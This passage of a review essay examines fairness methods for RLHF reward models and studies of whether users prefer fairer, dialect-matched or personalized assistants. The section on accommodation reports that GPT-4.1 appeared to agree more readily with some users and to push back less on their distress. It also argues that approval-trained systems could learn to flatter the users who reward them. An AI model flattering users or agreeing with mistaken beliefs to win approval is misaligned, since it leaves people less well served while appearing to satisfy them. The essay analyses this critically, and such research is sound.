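*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats rewards as a resource to share out evenly. For each comparison $i$, let $a_i=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$ be the margin by which the preferred response wins. The usual objective, $U$, is the average of $\log\sigma(a_i)$. The paper combines it with $F$, a measure of how equal the margins are, such as Jain's index (as in Self-Debias) times the number of comparisons. One version maximises $U+\alpha F$ and the other $U\cdot F^\gamma$. The second version needs a negative $\gamma$ because $U$ is never positive, so a positive $\gamma$ would give less equal margins a higher score.

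The added terms hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, but they improved the dialogue system. The accuracy was 78.1% without them, 78.4% with the sum and 77.5% with the product. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a system's answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length, the win rate of a system based on Llama 3 rose from 16.7% with DPO to 20.5% with the sum and 21.1% with the product. The answers got worse again when $\alpha$ was too large.

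"Fairness" here mostly means similar rewards for different types of data, such as requests that test helpfulness and requests that test harmlessness. The formula contains no demographic groups. Equal margins also aren't always desirable, because some responses are only slightly better than their alternatives. But in a brief check of social bias, the ordinary reward model tended to score stereotyped sentences higher than milder versions, and the new models scored the two more similarly.

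Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put demographic groups into the training directly. They minimise the Bradley–Terry loss under a limit on the gap between groups. In the simplest version, for any groups $i$ and $j$,

$$|q_i-q_j|\le\gamma,\qquad q_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)\mid S=i\big]$$

where $S$ is the protected attribute and $q_i$ is the average probability the model gives to the choices raters made. Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity, but it is closer to accuracy parity, since it requires the model to predict preferences equally well for every group. During training, a penalty grows for as long as a gap exceeds the limit.

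Three small language models were trained as reward models on preferences from people of known backgrounds, then tested on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. Bias on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen2.5. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. However, the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the limit, so some of the improvement may come from the data. The reward models also only chose among given answers, so the test doesn't show how a system trained on their rewards would converse.

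Demir and colleagues did train a system in this way. Their best method uses a rule-based swap, $s$, much like the one in CDA. Let $x$ and $x'$ be prompts about a woman and a man, and $y$ and $y'$ the system's responses to them. The method penalises

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,s(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',s(y))]\big)^2$$

The first part changes the gendered words in the system's response to the man and checks whether the edited response would get as high a reward for the woman's prompt as the response she received. Both rewards in each comparison are for the same prompt, so any constant in the reward model cancels.

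Systems trained this way earned about the same reward on ordinary prompts as those trained with the unmodified method, and the judges gave them the highest scores. Their remaining faults were mostly needless comments about identity. A simpler method trained systems to give words similar probabilities for both prompts. Those systems did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse in free text, where they inserted short demographic phrases. Every method slowed the growth of bias without stopping it.

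### What counts as a group

Methods that protect a group need a way to identify its members. The method of Ramesh and colleagues requires a group label for every rater, while MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from raters' choices. Its clustering sorted all the users correctly after four rounds, but the users were simulated and each followed one of two sets of instructions. With real raters, it might separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones. Those clusters could cut across race or gender, and a system that serves both clusters equally could still serve Black users worse. Broad demographic labels can also hide subgroups that are served worse, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work on subgroups.

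Accuracy estimates for small groups are noisy. Suppose a reward model is 70% accurate for each of 20 groups, and a developer estimates this from 100 comparisons per group. The lowest of the 20 estimates will typically be around 61%, so a developer following a worst-off rule would try to correct a difference that doesn't exist. Choi and colleagues' guarantee includes an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. This term is ten times as large when $n_{\min}$ is 100 as when it is 10,000.

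Members of a group also disagree with one another. In the example of X and Y, the minority's averages of 0.2 and 0.7 could come from ten people, of whom six rate X at 0 and Y at 1, and four rate X at 0.5 and Y at 0.25. Switching to Y to help the minority would make those four worse off. The survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues has the same weakness, because it treats each country's most popular answer as the right one, even if nearly half the country chose another. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* derives limits on each group's loss of welfare that hold however much its members differ, so these limits at least don't assume that a group has a single taste.

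Finally, rules about groups of raters protect the raters or users like them, but not the people a response is about. If the worst-off group of raters enjoyed demeaning jokes about women, MaxMin-RLHF would train the system to tell more of them. The matched prompts of Demir and colleagues cover the women in those jokes, because the method compares how the system writes about a woman and about a man in her place, regardless of what the raters enjoy.

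## Whether users are better served and more satisfied

A dialogue system can score higher on a reward model without satisfying its users more, so researchers have to show people the answers and ask whether they prefer the fairer ones.

### Rewritten answers and harmful originals

Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, tested a "mitigator", a small language model that rewrites another model's answer to remove a particular harm, such as social bias or profanity. Fifty-seven employees of one multinational company each compared 12 rewritten answers with the originals, three for each of four criteria. They preferred the rewritten answer in 66.8% of 684 judgments.

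| Criterion | Rewritten answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Fairness: free of prejudice and favouritism | 88% |
| Competence: the harm is gone | 66% |
| Relevance: useful for what the user asked | 63% |
| Faithfulness: the original meaning survives | 51% |

The original answers were much worse than what an assistant normally writes. The researchers generated the test material with language models and describe the originals as harmful or adversarial. In one example, a writer asks whether what they wear could affect how readers accept them. The original answer is "Absolutely!", followed by a warning that readers will judge unflattering clothes before reading a word, and advice to buy a new wardrobe. The rewritten answer is a vague sentence about professional dress and room for creativity.

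Unsurprisingly, people usually prefer a cleaned-up answer to a harmful one. A developer can't learn from the study whether users would prefer an ordinary assistant after fairness training to the same assistant before it.

The average also depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. For competence, participants preferred the rewritten answer 90% of the time on self-defence and 98% on moral values, but only 9% on patriotism. Replacing the patriotism question with one that scored as high as the other two would have raised the overall figure from 66.8% to about 74%.

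Relevance mattered most to the 17 participants interviewed. "If it isn't relevant, fairness doesn't help," one of them said. When the question was whether Harvard or Stanford is more prestigious, the mitigator gave only safe generalities, and people preferred the original response because it at least engaged with the question. Many wanted the mitigator to change only the harmful words.

Candello and colleagues split the results by language, location and experience, but not by gender or race. They report that on the fairness examples, non-native speakers of English were 85% less likely than native speakers to choose the rewritten answer, which is impossible if 88% of all choices favoured that answer. If the figure refers to odds, it would fit rates of roughly 78% for non-native speakers and 96% for native speakers.

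### How speakers of different Englishes rate the answers

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers of ten varieties of English to rate replies to messages in their own variety. At least 11 people rated the replies for each variety on five-point scales. Speakers of the eight varieties without "standard" status, such as Nigerian, Jamaican and Indian English, rated GPT-3.5's replies 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than speakers of standard American and British English did. They also rated the model's comprehension 9% lower, but its replies about 10% more respectful. Speakers of African American English did not rate the replies as more stereotyping.

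Some of these gaps may have other causes. Different people rated each variety and may have used the scales differently. The messages differed too, since the American and British ones came from Reddit, the Singaporean ones were text messages and the Nigerian ones were letters. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrites the same test questions in different varieties of English, so that only the language changes. It includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English. In Chicano English, the three models still answered more than 99% of the science questions correctly, but only 89% to 95% of those from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Part of this drop comes from the method, because a model may fail to repeat a correct answer it got by luck, and the questions it first got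 wrong are left out. A satisfaction survey could miss any real loss in accuracy, since users don't see the correct answer they would have got with different grammar.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested whether imitating the user's dialect would help. When they told GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style, ratings of its comprehension fell by 6% and ratings of stereotyping rose by 9%. Raters found GPT-4 with the same instruction warmer and better at understanding than GPT-3.5, but also 18% more stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues collected no GPT-4 replies without imitation, so it is unclear how much of that increase came from the imitation. A Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me", while a Singaporean called one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

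### Do speakers want an assistant that uses their dialect?

An assistant that answers everyone in standard English treats all users the same way, but only some of them speak that English at home. One could argue that equity requires the assistant to adapt to each group. If so, the bias that Mire and colleagues found in reward models, which often scored African American English lower, would directly hinder equity. Whether the argument is right depends partly on what speakers of each dialect want.

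*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) studied 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ Americans who used Queer slang. Each participant tried two assistants, one that wrote standard English ("I believe it's...") and one that used the participant's own variety ("Fa sho, I feel like it's..."). Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they saw the opening of an assistant's answer and decided whether to use it or work the answer out themselves.

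| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Speakers of Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the standard assistant | 70% | 50% |
| Used the standard assistant's answer | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Used the other assistant's answer | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Trust | Higher for standard | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower for standard | Lower for standard |
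| Feeling of a social presence | No clear difference | Higher for slang |

The preference among speakers of African American English is large, but the differences in trust, satisfaction and frustration are only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference in how often Queer slang speakers used the two assistants' answers could be due to chance.

Participants' reasons suggest that better imitation of African American English would solve only part of the problem. Some thought the dialect sounded fake, "like a joke and not natural". Others objected to any AI using it, especially one whose programmers weren't Black. Some associated the dialect with improper English, or expected a computer to sound formal. These last reasons make it harder to use satisfaction as a measure of fairness, because people's preferences can reflect the same stigma that puts the dialect at a disadvantage elsewhere.

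The experiment also differed from normal use because participants never saw a complete answer and couldn't reply, and the questions were all in standard English. The statistical comparisons excluded 99 speakers of African American English because they hadn't perceived the assistants' language as intended. The results therefore apply to dialect that users notice, and subtler use of dialect might bother them less.

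For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in 100 conversations, using light, medium or heavy African American English. The chatbots played roles such as doctor and teacher. Twelve students who regularly spoke the dialect rated the results. The standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy dialect scored worst, and the researchers think it seemed exaggerated and offensive because it averaged more than three changes per turn to show pronunciation.

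With speech, by contrast, eight raters would rather have used a chatbot with an African American voice and standard wording than one with a standard American voice. They found it more like themselves and easier to communicate with. But Finch and colleagues made each accent from a recording of one person, so the raters may have liked that speaker's voice more than the accent. The raters also watched finished conversations instead of having their own.

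### Which parts of a dialect to copy

A system doesn't have to copy everything about the way its users write. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers, linguists where possible, which grammatical features of their national variety people use and which an assistant should use. Depending on the variety, the annotators rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard linguistic atlas as unsuitable for an assistant. For example, they all said that people often use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that an assistant should not.

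Vocabulary and spelling leave more room for adaptation. An assistant can call an Irish user's linen closet a "hot press" and write "organise" without imitating anyone's grammar. Knowing local vocabulary also helps it carry out requests correctly, because a British user who asks it to buy red pants wants underwear. But the assistant first has to recognise the user's variety of English. Even leading models identified the variety correctly only about 70% of the time, and none of the 17 models that Oh and colleagues tested reached 40% for Canadian English. An assistant that adapted automatically would therefore often use the wrong variety.

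Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied how training affects this kind of matching. They wrote the same requests in several varieties and measured how much of the difference carried over into the replies:

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{r_v-r_s}{p_v-p_s}$$

Here $p_v$ and $p_s$ are the shares of possible places where a dialect feature appears in the dialect request and in the matching standard request, and $r_v$ and $r_s$ are the same shares for the replies. Phrases copied from the request don't count. If dialect features appear in 50% of possible places in the dialect requests and 5% in the replies to them, but never in the standard requests or their replies, the ratio is 0.1.

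In one open model, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 before fine-tuning to 0.060 after all later training. For African American English, it fell from 0.022 to almost zero. The replies to different users thus became more alike. But Kou and colleagues compared how preference training changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. A test of the finished replies alone could miss this difference.

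Training a model to match its users' dialect can easily overshoot. When Kou and colleagues added 60,000 comparisons that rewarded replies in African American English or Singlish, a small model began to use dialect with people who had written in standard English. In one run, its Singlish replies used the features it had been trained on at more than nine times the user's own rate. A revised set of comparisons also penalised using too much dialect, too little, or any at all with users of standard English. Training on this set increased matching without a detectable rise in dialect for those users or a loss in following instructions. These results only count dialect features, and the researchers leave it to speakers to decide whether they want such replies.

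On present evidence, a sensible default is for the system to understand every variety of English equally well and answer in plain standard English, with local spelling and vocabulary where the user's variety is clear. About 30% of the speakers of African American English in Basoah and colleagues' experiment preferred the assistant that used it, so users should be able to choose dialect, but the other 70% shouldn't receive it automatically.

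### Five days with a personalized assistant

Adapting to the individual avoids guessing what a whole group wants. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people value it. The 992 participants who completed the trial talked to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three versions:

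- The control version kept no information between conversations.
- The memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's background, personality, life events and hobbies.

Participants rated the memory and survey versions as clearly more tailored to them, but not as more competent, appropriate or useful. Competence ratings rose by about 0.14 points per session in all three groups. After the first session, the personalized versions' ratings were within 0.03 points of the control's, and they did not rise significantly faster. Appropriateness ratings hardly changed over the five days.

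In the first session, personalization made people less willing to take the advice, by about 0.35 standard deviations with the memory version and 0.41 with the survey version. The memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so stored facts can't explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may have changed its replies. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest with the survey version.

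The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits. It also covered only relationship advice, and personalization may matter more for health or schoolwork. The main limitation for equity is that these comparisons average over all participants, which could hide differences between groups. Participants also saw only their own answers, so they couldn't have noticed the kind of stereotypes that Eloundou and colleagues found more often when ChatGPT's Memory supplied the user's name.

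### When agreement replaces good advice

Users may like an assistant because it agrees with them, even when an objection would help them more. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this might happen in about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted users' messages into types, such as distress, requests for help and statements of belief, and the replies into types such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement. The researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

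When users stated a belief, GPT-4.1 was an estimated 19 percentage points more likely to agree with women than with men. When users expressed distress about themselves, the model was 10 points less likely to push back, set a boundary or suggest outside help if the user was a woman. Women fared better when they asked for help, as they were 15 points more likely to get practical advice.

Chu and colleagues call their comparisons of user groups exploratory, and the gender results are among the weaker ones. They had enough data for 518 comparisons, about 26 of which would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences existed. The gender difference in agreement passes only the loosest of the study's three standards, which doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. Users also chose their own topics, so women's and men's beliefs may have deserved different amounts of agreement.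 A counterfactual test that kept the beliefs identical and changed only the user's gender would separate these explanations.

A difference in how GPT-4.1 treated people with more symptoms of depression, anxiety and loneliness has better statistical support, though it is still exploratory. When these users described distress caused by other people or events, the model was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question than it was for other users.

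Neither comparison includes satisfaction ratings, so the audit doesn't establish that women were happier with the extra agreement or that it harmed them. But it illustrates how users could be more satisfied without being better served. If women enjoyed the agreement, they would report better treatment in a survey, even if some of their beliefs were mistaken and men got a useful correction. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which flattering advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. A system trained on approval could learn to give such advice most often to the users who reward it most.

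### Whose satisfaction researchers have measured

There is no good evidence of a general trade-off between fairness and satisfaction, but few experiments could have detected one. People in Candello and colleagues' study liked having prejudice removed as long as the answer still addressed the question. In the fantasy game LIGHT, evaluators found the debiased chatbot about as engaging as the original. Smith and Williams found that one of their methods made BlenderBot seem less human, though their other methods avoided this problem.

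Whether fairness reduces satisfaction also depends on how fairness is defined. Many speakers of African American English would be less satisfied if it meant replying to each group in its own dialect. But there is no obvious reason for anyone to object if it means completing tasks equally often for every group. For example, an assistant could keep replying in the same dialect and still reduce the gap that Seshadri and colleagues found in completed shopping tasks.

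Researchers have studied user reactions most directly among speakers of different varieties of English, but even these speakers mostly judged prepared replies instead of their own conversations. There is much less evidence about women and men, religious groups and disabled people. Studies often include raters from these groups but report only one average for everyone. Ratings also omit the views of the person being discussed, whom a reply can insult even if it satisfies the user.

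A direct test would give real users the same assistant with and without fairness training, then compare satisfaction and task success within each group. None of the experiments here did this.
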